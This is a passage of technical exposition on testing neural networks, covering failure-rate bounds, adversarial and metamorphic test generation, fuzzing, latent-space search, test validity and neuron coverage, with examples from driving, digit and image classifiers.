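Some failures escape a held-out set simply because they are rare. Suppose a network fails with probability $p$ on each input and a tester runs $n$ independent tests. The probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ for small $p$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because a network with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all $n$ tests. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in 100,000 inputs, a tester needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$ and the required number of tests to about 470,000.

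*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than losing 100 million miles of good driving. Its cars are worth deploying only if they cause less than one accident per 100 million miles, and by the $3/n$ rule the company would need 300 million accident-free miles to show that they do. The tests also have to be independent. Consecutive video frames from the same drive are nearly identical, so 300,000 frames from ten drives provide far less evidence than 300,000 independent tests.

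The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. If they came from development data, it limits the failure rate under $P$, not under $Q$. To convert one into the other, let $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ be the ratio between an input's probability in production and in development. As long as the network behaves the same way on the same input, the production failure rate is

$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f \text{ fails on } x\}\right].$$

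Uesato and colleagues use the same identity for a different purpose and state that it requires the test distribution to give some probability to every input on which a failure could occur. If $w(x)$ never exceeds some number $W$, then $R_Q \le W R_P$, and $n$ development tests without a failure give a bound of $3W/n$ on the production failure rate.

For the vehicle whose night driving rises from 5% to 40%, $W$ is 8. The 300,000 clean tests then guarantee at most 8 failures in 100,000 production images, and the developers would need 2.4 million clean tests to guarantee at most 1 in 100,000. The guarantee is weaker because only about 15,000 of the 300,000 test images show night scenes, and all the remaining failures might occur in such scenes.

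If a condition is missing from the development data, $W$ is infinite and there is no bound. Suppose one production image in 1,000 shows fog and the network fails on half of the foggy images. It then fails on one production image in 2,000, 50 times the supposed limit, yet it can still pass all 300,000 development tests.

### DeepMind's experiments with mazes and falls

In 2018, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind looked for hidden failures in agents that had learned by trial and error, using rewards. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* describes their search, mentioned earlier, in which they optimized the structure of computer-generated 3D mazes to make agents with human-level average performance fail.

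Kohli and colleagues report that the agents kept failing in most attempts even after the researchers simplified the mazes by removing many of the walls, so difficulty doesn't explain these failures. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with a significantly different design. A developer who trained a second agent and compared the two could therefore have missed the problem, since both might fail in the same mazes.

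It is less clear how often such a maze would come up in use. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, point out that the search produced mazes that could not occur under the training distribution. The experiment is good evidence that average performance can hide severe failures on simple inputs, but it does not measure the failure rate in any real environment.

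Uesato and colleagues looked for rare failures within the ordinary distribution. One of their agents drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. Another controlled a simulated human body that had to stay upright from a random standing pose. The typical body-controlling agent fell once in 110,000 episodes (attempts from start to finish). A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training took, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

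They wanted to train a second network to predict which starting conditions would lead to failure, but the finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples. So they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They then drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

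| Median of five agents | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Body control: episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Body control: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Uesato and colleagues report that the search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for body control. The search times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for body control. With training included, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for body control.

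Finding a failure quickly doesn't reveal how often failures occur, because the search deliberately picks bad cases. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with weights. If $g(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure from starting condition $x$, they accepted each randomly drawn condition with probability $\sqrt{g(x)}$ and counted any resulting failure as $1/\sqrt{g(x)}$. With $T$ accepted conditions $x_t$, and $c_t$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

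$$\hat p = Z \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{g(x_t)}},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{g(x)}$ over ordinary random conditions. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 driving episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For body control it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. It can still go wrong if the predictor gives a very low risk to a dangerous condition. The method then rarely tries that condition, and with a limited number of episodes it will often underestimate the failure rate.

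The estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of a body-controlling agent, and 36 of them never fell in random testing, so their scores gave no basis for choosing among them. With the failure predictor, the researchers could pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the latest version would not have worked, because reliability went up and down during training.

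The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran recorded configurations of a simulated parking task with the finished agent. Of the 132 failures in the training log, 71 had become successes, and another 20 configurations that had succeeded now failed. A tester who relied on the log alone would pursue many problems that no longer exist and miss some new ones.

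Later researchers have improved on the original results. Biagiola and Tonella found 50% more failures than the 2018 sampling method across three tasks by altering configurations to raise their predicted risk, instead of only ranking random ones. Xu and colleagues trained a predictor that simulates how an episode would unfold. With the same number of simulator runs, they found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest earlier method, depending on the task.

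### Larger and fresher held-out sets

A larger held-out set helps reveal failures that are rare in the development data. The developers of the road-sign classifier need about 500,000 labeled images to collect 100 examples of a sign that appears once in 5,000 images. They also have to report the accuracy on those signs separately, because misclassifying all 100 would lower the overall score by only 0.02 percentage points.

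If the development data don't contain a condition, more data from the same source won't show how a network performs under it. In the retinal study, thousands more images from the four familiar cameras would have made the performance estimates for those cameras more precise, but the 287 images from the new camera were more informative about how the versions would differ on that camera.

Newly collected data can have the same limitation if it is collected the same way. ImageNet-V2 is a later test set meant to be a fresh sample from ImageNet's distribution. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation between training runs was 0.071 points on this set, while the variance was at least six times as high on each of three shifted test sets. The new photographs therefore exposed differences between the networks much less than the shifted sets did.

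A random sample of recent production inputs, with correct labels, is much more useful. The error rate on this sample directly estimates the production error rate, and the sample can include failures that nobody thought to look for. For a program that sorts vacation photos, where 1% errors are tolerable and anyone can supply the labels, a few thousand recent pictures may be all the testing worth doing. The trial of the mammography system on current cases was similar, and it revealed the need for a new threshold before the system affected anyone's care.

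But handling 10,000 production inputs without a failure only shows that a network's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is far too high for a car that makes many decisions a minute. Developers also can't sample production inputs for a new product before its release, unless they can run it silently alongside an existing service. And a sample reflects the period when it was collected, so one from July will contain no snowy road signs, although developers who think of snow can photograph such signs in winter or generate pictures of them at any time.

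## How test generators search for failures

A program that generates test inputs needs something to vary, a way to choose the next variation, and a test oracle, which decides whether an output is right or wrong. The oracle is usually the hardest part. Unlike a held-out photograph, a newly generated image has no label, and paying people to label thousands of them would cancel much of the saving. The main methods differ largely in how they judge outputs without such labels.

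### Comparing several models

If three networks do the same job and one disagrees with the other two, at least one of the three is wrong. Differential testing uses such disagreements as its oracle. Software engineers had long used it on compilers and PDF viewers, and in 2017 Pei and colleagues applied it to neural networks with a tool called DeepXplore.

The tool starts from a seed, an unlabeled input that all the models put in the same class $c$. It picks one model $j$ at random and alters the input so that this model's score for $c$ falls while the other models' scores stay high. It also tries to activate a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated, so that the tests don't all expose the same fault. Both aims go into one objective, which the tool maximizes:

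$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is model $k$'s score for class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the inactive neuron. A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more weight on fooling model $j$, and a larger $\lambda_2$ puts more weight on the neuron's output.

DeepXplore searches by gradient ascent, which resembles training except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. It calculates how the objective changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the objective, and repeats until the models disagree.

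Two toy models are enough to show one step. Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the models' scores for "car" are

$$A = 0.3 + 0.6x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad B = 0.1 + 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2.$$

Each model answers "car" if its score is above 0.5 and "face" otherwise. One hidden neuron outputs $x_1$ and counts as active when its output exceeds 0.6. The generator tries to mislead model $B$, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. The objective's gradient is $0.6 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5$ for the first pixel and $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ for the second. A step of size 0.3 therefore brightens the first pixel by 0.15 and darkens the second by 0.18.

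| Image $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score of $A$ | Score of $B$ | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (0.50, 0.50) | 0.70, car | 0.60, car | 0.50, inactive |
| After a free step (0.65, 0.32) | 0.75, car | 0.49, face | 0.65, active |
| After darkening only (0.35, 0.35) | 0.58, car | 0.45, face | 0.35, inactive |

Unrestricted steps like this one can produce images that no camera would take, so DeepXplore limits them. Under its lighting constraint, every pixel changes by the same amount, and the average of the gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker. In the toy example the average is $-0.05$, so both pixels get darker. Darkening them by 0.15 still makes the models disagree, though the neuron stays inactive. A second constraint confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. A third allows only the darkening of tiny scattered patches, which imitates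 dirt. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so the app keeps working.

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on their fifteen networks and five datasets, with 2,000 seeds for each network. They found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network on which the models disagreed. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but on a slightly darker version it steered right, into the guardrail. They report an average of about one failure per second on a laptop. Finding the first failure took as little as a fifth of a second for handwritten digits, about one second for photographs and six to eight seconds for Android apps.

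Tests made by altering a seed image can imitate dusk, glare or a dirty lens, but not an unfamiliar road layout or a new type of patient, because the rest of the picture still comes from the seed.

Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem because developers usually build their networks independently, but DeepMind's maze failures carried over even between agents with different designs. DeepXplore's three models for each task also differed in design, but they were trained on the same dataset. If that dataset had no snowy road signs, all three could misread them in the same way, and DeepXplore would not report the error.

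A related difficulty is that disagreements are hard to find between models that are too similar. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on sets that differed by a single image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With 10,000 differing images, it needed 257 steps on average. The method could also be used to compare the same weights on development and production hardware, where any sizable disagreement would reveal a fault in the computation, but the search might take a long time to find one.

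### Changes that should leave the answer alone

Metamorphic testing needs only one model. The tester may not know the right answer for an input but does know how the answer should respond to a certain change. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies the idea to steering networks, illustrates it with a program that computes sines. Nobody has to know the sine of 0.7 to check that the program gives the same result for $0.7 + 2\pi$. In general, the tester chooses a change to the input, $f_I$, and a matching change to the output, $f_O$, and checks that

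$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

for many inputs $i$ of the program $p$. For an image classifier, $f_I$ might add rain, and $f_O$ would leave the label as it was.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used nine such changes on three networks that had done well in a public competition to predict steering angles. They adjusted brightness and contrast, shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred the road images, and added fog and rain. The steering angle should stay nearly the same, but "nearly" has to become a number. If the rule demands an identical angle, it raises constant false alarms, because a driver can safely choose from a range of angles. A loose rule misses real errors. Their compromise was

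$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE},$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the transformed image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the originals.

The angles are fractions of the maximum, 25 degrees, so a network with an MSE of 0.06 has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.06} \times 25 \approx 6$ degrees. The rule then allows an error of about 6 degrees on a transformed image with $\lambda = 1$, and about 14 degrees with $\lambda = 5$.

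Tian and colleagues found thousands of violations. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered images that broke the rule and 0.035 on their originals, equivalent to steering errors of roughly 16 and 5 degrees. Part of that gap arises because the rule selects images with large errors. Some violations were not faults, because a change such as a 30-degree rotation may alter the correct steering angle. The team therefore reported failures only for changes such as small rotations, fog and rain.

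The method covers bad weather and badly mounted cameras, but only as well as the transformation imitates them. DeepTest made its rain and fog with Photoshop filters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. A filter can draw streaks across a picture, but it leaves the road surface dry and the other cars' headlights off. DeepRoad instead changed the weather with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. Even with realistic images, the method assumes the original answer is still right, so it can't test how a car responds when cones close its lane unless the tester can state how the answer should change.

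### Fuzzing

Transformations can be stacked in far more ways than anyone could try. Coverage-guided fuzzing is a feedback loop for choosing among them. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and identified the assumption behind it: tests that exercise more of a model's behavior are more likely to uncover errors. (Whether neuron coverage, the best-known measure, deserves that trust is disputed.)

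Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compared 84 versions of the loop on four image datasets. Their program works as follows:

1. It puts test images that the network classifies correctly into a queue.
2. It takes an image from the queue and applies a transformation, such as fog, motion blur or a change in contrast.
3. If the network now gives a wrong answer, it saves the image as a failure.
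4. If the answer is still right but the image has increased coverage, it returns the image to the queue for further changes.
5. Otherwise it discards the image.

The oracle is again metamorphic, because each altered image keeps its original label. In one failure, the network classified a house number 6 as a 5 after an automatic contrast adjustment, though a person would still see a 6.

The rule for picking the next image to alter strongly affected how many of the original images led to failures. TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer, picks from the five newest images in the queue and one random image, so it keeps altering descendants of the same few originals. Only 7% of the available originals led to any failure. DeepHunter, another fuzzer, makes an image less likely to be picked each time it is used, and 65% of the originals led to failures. Vekariya and colleagues reached 78% by limiting each original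 to about 100 alterations.

The choice of coverage measure mainly affected how long the runs took. One measure uses only the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its class, and a run took about two hours. Another divides each neuron's range into 1,500 sections and checks which ones the tests have reached. Its runs averaged more than two days and gave broadly similar results.

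Stacked transformations can imitate combinations of conditions that held-out data rarely contain, such as blur, fog and dusk in one image. The program can't add a pedestrian or change the shape of a road. Stacking increases the risk that a person could no longer recognize the picture, particularly because Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no strict limit on how much the pixels change in total.

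### Searching a generator's latent space

Testers can use a generative model to create an image with a new shape or pose instead of an altered copy. One common type has an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The set of possible codes is called the latent space. A point between the codes of an 8 and a 9 often decodes to a single plausible digit with features of both, whereas averaging their pixels produces an image of one digit laid over the other.

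Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, use this property in a tool called LATTE. It encodes a seed image and an "anchor" from a different class, then moves the seed's code part of the way toward the anchor's:

$$z' = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}).$$

With the default setting, $E = 3$, it goes 30% of the way. The tool then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook and decodes them. This replacement keeps the result close to codes that the decoder can handle. A test counts as a failure if the network's prediction differs from its prediction for the seed. In separate experiments, a failure was a disagreement between two networks.

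Each test takes only one such move, so the tool is fast. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it produced 6,284 changed predictions in 51 seconds. With the same number of tests, the earlier tool Mimicry, which refines each test repeatedly, produced 5,429 in 198 seconds, and another earlier tool, SINVAD, produced 815 in 72 seconds.

A changed prediction may still be correct. An 8 that has moved 30% of the way toward a 9 might now be a 9 or an unrecognizable shape. Duan and colleagues therefore treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. They used a separate vision network to measure how far the tests had drifted from their seeds. Larger steps produced more failures and more drift, but beyond $E = 3$ or $4$ the number of failures leveled off while the drift kept growing.

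Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, had people judge the images. They generated pictures with a StyleGAN2 model and pulled each code $w$ toward the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

At $\psi = 0.6$, a code keeps 60% of its distance from the average, so the images are more typical and less varied. The researchers then mixed in features of a rival class and looked for the smallest mixture that changed the classifier's answer. Two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class. For handwritten digits, 11 of 25 images were valid at $\psi = 1$, 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 17 of 25 at $\psi = 0.5$. For small color photographs, 17 of 25 were valid at the best setting.

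The samples are small and LATTE uses a different kind of generator, so these percentages don't apply to it. But they are a good reason to distrust a raw count of changed predictions. When 14 of 25 apparent failures no longer show the original digit, the classifier may be responding to a real change in the image in more than half of the cases counted as errors.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried a simpler search, lowering $\psi$ step by step until the classifier's prediction changed. For clothing images, this search found 25 valid failures from 93 starting codes. Mixing needed at least 392 codes to find a similar number, whichever fixed value of $\psi$ was used.

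Latent search gets further from the seed than pixel changes do, but its generative model can only recombine what it has learned. If the model was trained on the same images as the network under test, and none of them show snow, it can't add snow. It is then a good source of unusual inputs from the development distribution, including combinations missing from the held-out set, but a poor source of conditions that exist only in production.

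### Named features and written requirements

A tester who finds a failure in latent space may not be able to say what kind of input it is. *DeepHyperion* (2021) searches over features that people name in advance. For handwritten digits, these might be how bold the strokes are and how many breaks they have. With ten levels of each, they form a map of 100 cells. The program generates digits, measures their features and keeps the digit in each cell that the classifier is most likely to misclassify. The goal is to fill the whole map instead of collecting many similar failures.

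A cluster of bad cells on the map describes a possible blind spot, such as faint digits with broken strokes, which developers can then look for in production data. The method requires experts to choose the features and a way to measure and alter them, which is manageable for pen strokes but much harder for street scenes. The map doesn't show differences in features that the experts didn't think to include.

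*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from written requirements. For example, one requirement is that the driving network must not accelerate when a vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 meters ahead. The condition becomes a text prompt for an image generator, and the rule about acceleration becomes the oracle. Every generated image should show a vehicle close ahead, so any output above zero acceleration is a failure, and nobody has to label the images.

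This requirement is based on a Virginia traffic law against following too closely, but is deliberately weaker than the law. Ten meters is closer than the law permits, and the requirement forbids acceleration but doesn't require braking. A network that violates the requirement therefore also violates the law, but a network that satisfies it may still break the law.

A general-purpose image generator did not work well enough by itself because some of its pictures showed cars traveling in the wrong direction or moved the camera up and down. Mozumder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on training images that already met the condition. A program had identified these images from descriptions of where the lanes and vehicles were. In tests with 23 requirements and four datasets, they found that the generated images were realistic and varied, usually matched the condition, and revealed faults.

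Testers can use requirements to test situations in which the answer ought to change, which is difficult with metamorphic rules. If a new law redefines a safe distance, they can rewrite the requirement and generate new tests, so the method can also handle some concept shift. But fine-tuning the generator requires examples of each condition and makes its images resemble the training data. Mozumder and colleagues want this resemblance because unrealistic tests can give misleading results. The images will therefore also tend to reflect the weather, roads and camera of the development environment. A tester could ask the generator without fine-tuning for a snowstorm, since it has learned from a much wider range of images, but would then have to check more carefully that the results look like what the car's camera would record.

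### Retraining on the failures

Developers can add the failures to the training data and train again, but they first need to label them. Pei and colleagues labeled theirs by a majority vote among their three models. They added 100 of DeepXplore's inputs to 60,000 handwritten digits and trained three small networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by one to three percentage points more than it did with 100 random or adversarial inputs. The "up to 3%" in the paper's summary is this advantage over other added data. It can't be a gain over the networks' original accuracy, which was already between 98.3% and 99.0% on ordinary test digits.

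Developers can also use failures to find faulty training data. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s. They searched for inputs that a network trained on the clean data classified as 9 and a network trained on the mislabeled data classified as 1, then looked up the training images most similar to those inputs. This identified 95.6% of the mislabeled digits, though a developer with a corrupted dataset may not have a clean network.

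Vekariya and colleagues report much larger gains. After retraining, average accuracy on fuzzed images that the networks had not trained on rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on the original test sets fell by only 0.37 percentage points. The initial accuracy had to be low because the fuzzer saved only images that the network got wrong. The new test images also came from the same set of transformations as the retraining images, so the result shows that the networks learned to handle those particular kinds of fog and blur, but it is little evidence of how they would handle fog in production.

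The comparison is also flawed because the fuzzer took its starting images from the original test sets. The networks therefore retrained on altered copies of the images later used to measure their accuracy, so both results are probably too favorable.

However, retraining on failures from TensorFuzz, which came from a small share of the original images, lowered accuracy on the original test sets by an average of 21 points, and by 43 points on the dataset with 100 classes. A developer who checked only the fuzzed images could have missed this drop and released a much worse network. Failures used for retraining also become less useful as tests, much as web-scale training data made ImageNet-C less informative, so the developer needs new kinds of failure to judge the retrained network.

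### Failures that may never occur in use

A search can find inputs that no user will ever supply. Tian and colleagues raise this problem, so they used realistic transformations instead of arbitrary changes that activate neurons. DeepXplore's results on photographs give some support to the objection, since 2,000 seeds produced between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of the three photograph classifiers. If almost every picture has a failure nearby, finding one more is very weak evidence of how the network will do in production.

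The exact image that a search produces will almost certainly never recur, so the failure matters only if the network also fails on similar images that will appear in production. A tester can check this without another search. Suppose DeepXplore finds a failure on a darkened road image. The tester darkens a fresh random sample of road images by similar amounts and counts the errors. If the network fails on 8% of them, and 5% of driving takes place in such light, the condition accounts for errors on about $0.08 \times 0.05 = 0.4\%$ of production images. If the network fails on almost none of them, the original failure was peculiar to one picture and the tester can set it aside. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the darkened images resemble dusk and on the guess about how much driving happens then.

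Some of the conditions that these tools vary have contributed to accidents. Tian and colleagues list a crash at a Hyundai competition in 2014, where rain and the direction of the sun kept the sensors from detecting lane markings and even pedestrians, and the Tesla crash, reported in 2016, in which the driver died after the camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky. These crashes show that rain and poor contrast belong in a test suite for cars, though they don't prove that a generator would have found either failure beforehand.

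Whether developers can ignore a rare failure depends on how often they run the network and how much harm an error does. A thousand cars that each process 30 images a second for ten hours a day will process about a billion images daily, so a failure that affects one image in a billion will occur about once a day. That may be worth investigating in a car, particularly if the error lasts for more than one frame. In a program that sorts vacation photos, such a rare failure isn't worth investigating, and neither are most of the failures that gradient ascent can find.

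## Which generated tests count, and when there are enough

A test generator may report 2,000 failures, but some of the images may show nothing recognizable, and others may have changed into a different object that the network classified correctly. A tester has to find out which failures are real before drawing conclusions. The tester also needs a way to judge whether the suite is thorough, and has to choose which inputs to label, because labeling takes people's time.

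### Valid inputs and correct labels

Ordinary programs often check their own inputs. A square-root function, for example, can stop with an error if it receives a negative number. But a neural network produces an answer for any array of numbers of the right size. Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) that an animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns the name of an animal. The tester therefore has to check separately whether each test input is valid. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since a digitally altered picture of a dog can look very strange and still obviously show a dog.

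A valid test also needs a correct label, and software engineers call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. The direct way to get a label is to ask a person, since a program that always gave the correct one would make the network unnecessary.

Test generators avoid the need for human labels by reusing the original image's label, which may no longer fit the altered image, or by comparing the outputs of several networks. Comparison misses errors that the networks share, and Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that it also flagged several correct answers as errors. Many tasks also don't have several accurate networks to compare.

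To measure how often generators produce bad tests, Riccio and Tonella ran five of them on handwritten digits, small photographs of house numbers and ImageNet photographs. All the tests were meant to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, and all had made the network give a different answer. Two of the 220 participants looked at each image and either chose a class or said it didn't belong to the task. House numbers had the worst results, even after the researchers dropped images on which the two participants disagreed.

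| Generator | How it makes a test | Valid, according to people | Valid tests that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | changes lighting or covers patches | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | adds faint noise | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | moves through a latent space | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | alters the early layers of a generative model | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | redraws the digit from its outline | 61% | 9% |

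Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, but most no longer looked like a 5, and one had become a 1. Only about 8% of its reported failures were real misclassifications, because 90% of the images were valid and only 9% of those kept their label. Images kept their labels more often in the other tasks. For ImageNet, at least 83% of the valid images did, though each generator supplied only 20 images.

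The figure for DLFuzz is odd, because noise that faint shouldn't turn a 5 into another digit. The photographs are tiny and sometimes include part of a neighboring number, so people may have had trouble reading some of the originals too. If so, the generators changed labels somewhat less often than the table suggests.

A tester can estimate how many reported failures are real by checking a random sample. Suppose a generator reports 2,000 failures, and people check a random 100 of them and find that 40 are valid and correctly labeled. Then about 40% of the reported failures are real, give or take ten percentage points, which is between 600 and 1,000 failures.

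### Valid to a person or likely under the training data

Researchers have also tried to automate the check. They train an encoder and a decoder on the same images as the network under test, then measure how well the pair reconstructs each new test. The pair does much worse on images unlike the training images, so the program rejects any test with a poor score.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, applied such a validator to three generators and eight classifiers of digits and house numbers. They set the threshold for digits at the score that best separated digits from pictures of clothing. On average, the validator rejected 42% of the tests. One generator, DeepConcolic, produced no tests that passed. When DeepXplore covered part of a digit with a rectangle, over 90% of the results failed, but when it darkened small patches,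 fewer than 1% did.

Dola and colleagues then added the validator's score to DeepXplore's objective, so the search stayed close to familiar images. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7 minutes. All the tests from this version were valid, but only according to the validator that guided the search.

"Invalid" in these results means unlikely under a model of the training data, which is not what a person would mean by it. Riccio and Tonella compared the two meanings by running Dola's validator and a similar one, SelfOracle, on tests that people had judged. The validators accepted 84% of the tests on average and agreed with people 78% of the time. People rejected so few tests that, by the same averaging, a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time.

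The individual disagreements are more informative than the average. People accepted 75 of DeepXplore's digits and rejected 18. Dola's validator rejected 65 of those 75 and accepted all 18 that people rejected. Every digit in the training data has a pure black background, so a slightly gray background was enough for a bad score. Some of DeepXplore's lighting changes left an image almost entirely black or white. Such an image may be easy to reconstruct even though it contains no readable digit.

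DeepJanus generated house numbers in plain black and white, unlike any photograph in the training data. People considered 61% of these images valid, but one validator accepted none of them and the other accepted 1%. By contrast, both validators accepted all 20 of Sinvad's pizza images, but the two people judging them agreed on only ten, and they rejected four of those. The rejected images were jumbles of familiar textures that formed no recognizable object.

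The 42% figure therefore probably overstates how many tests a person would discard, at least for DeepXplore's digits. It is still a fair measure of how far the generated tests differed from the training data.

The difference between the two meanings matters most under distribution shift. Suppose no image in the development data shows a road sign with snow on it. A validator trained on those data will tend to give snowy signs a poor score, and a tester who uses it as a filter will discard the tests that could have revealed the network's failures on such signs. The filtered suite will resemble the held-out data, which the generated suite was supposed to improve on.

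Dola and colleagues still have a reason to filter. A network can't be expected to be accurate where it had hardly any training examples, so a failure there is weak evidence of how well it learned its task. The strength of this reason depends on what the finished product does with an unfamiliar input. SelfOracle was originally a monitor for self-driving systems. If a car hands control to a driver whenever such a monitor raises an alarm, its developers can test the steering network mainly on familiar inputs, but they also need to test the handover and find out how often snow would trigger it. If the car keeps driving itself, the test suite should include snowy signs.

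The validator's score is more useful for deciding which tests people should look at first. A test that scores badly but that a person can easily label shows something the development data lacked, and it may be among the most valuable in the suite. People still need to check tests that score well, because a 5 that has turned into an ordinary 1 will pass.

### Neuron coverage as a measure of thoroughness

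A suite can consist entirely of valid, correctly labeled tests and still be nearly worthless, for instance if it contains a thousand slightly different copies of one photograph. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage to measure how much of a network's behavior a suite exercises. For a test suite $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

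where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. On one input, four neurons have outputs above 0, and one has an output above 0.75. Coverage is $4/6 \approx 67\%$ with a threshold of 0 and $1/6 \approx 17\%$ with a threshold of 0.75. If a second input slightly activates the two remaining neurons, coverage at the lower threshold rises to 100%, whether or not the network classified either input correctly.

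The original argument for neuron coverage was that it is harder to satisfy than code coverage. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 images in a standard test set of digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which left neurons for further tests to cover. But these percentages depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. Sekhon and Fleming set it to 0 and needed only two inputs to cover every neuron of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. They found many more failures after coverage had reached 100%.

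One weakness is that the measure counts each neuron separately. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, which could in principle be on or off in $2^{52}$ (about 4.5 quadrillion) combinations. Sekhon and Fleming proposed counting combinations of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. Across three digit classifiers, 550 generated tests covered 98.5% of the neurons on average, but only 31% of these combinations. The stricter measure leaves more room for improvement, but tests that satisfy it won't necessarily find more faults.

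Invalid tests also raise coverage. In one of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of LeNet-1's 52 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 neurons, or 0.808. Across all their networks, generators and coverage measures, the invalid tests did at least as well as the valid ones 72% of the time. In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly runs the code that handles errors, so its contribution to coverage is easy to separate. A network has no such code, so the same neurons process both valid and invalid inputs.

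Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. They took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that spread activity more evenly over each layer, which raised coverage. By varying the term's strength and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. In 64 comparisons, coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attacks' success only twice, and the correlation was negative 33 times. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. Some classes activate more neurons than others, and raising coverage shifted the networks' answers toward the classes that activate more neurons.

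A "fault" in this study was a successful attack, so the results don't directly measure how well coverage finds natural failures such as snowy signs. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of a search.

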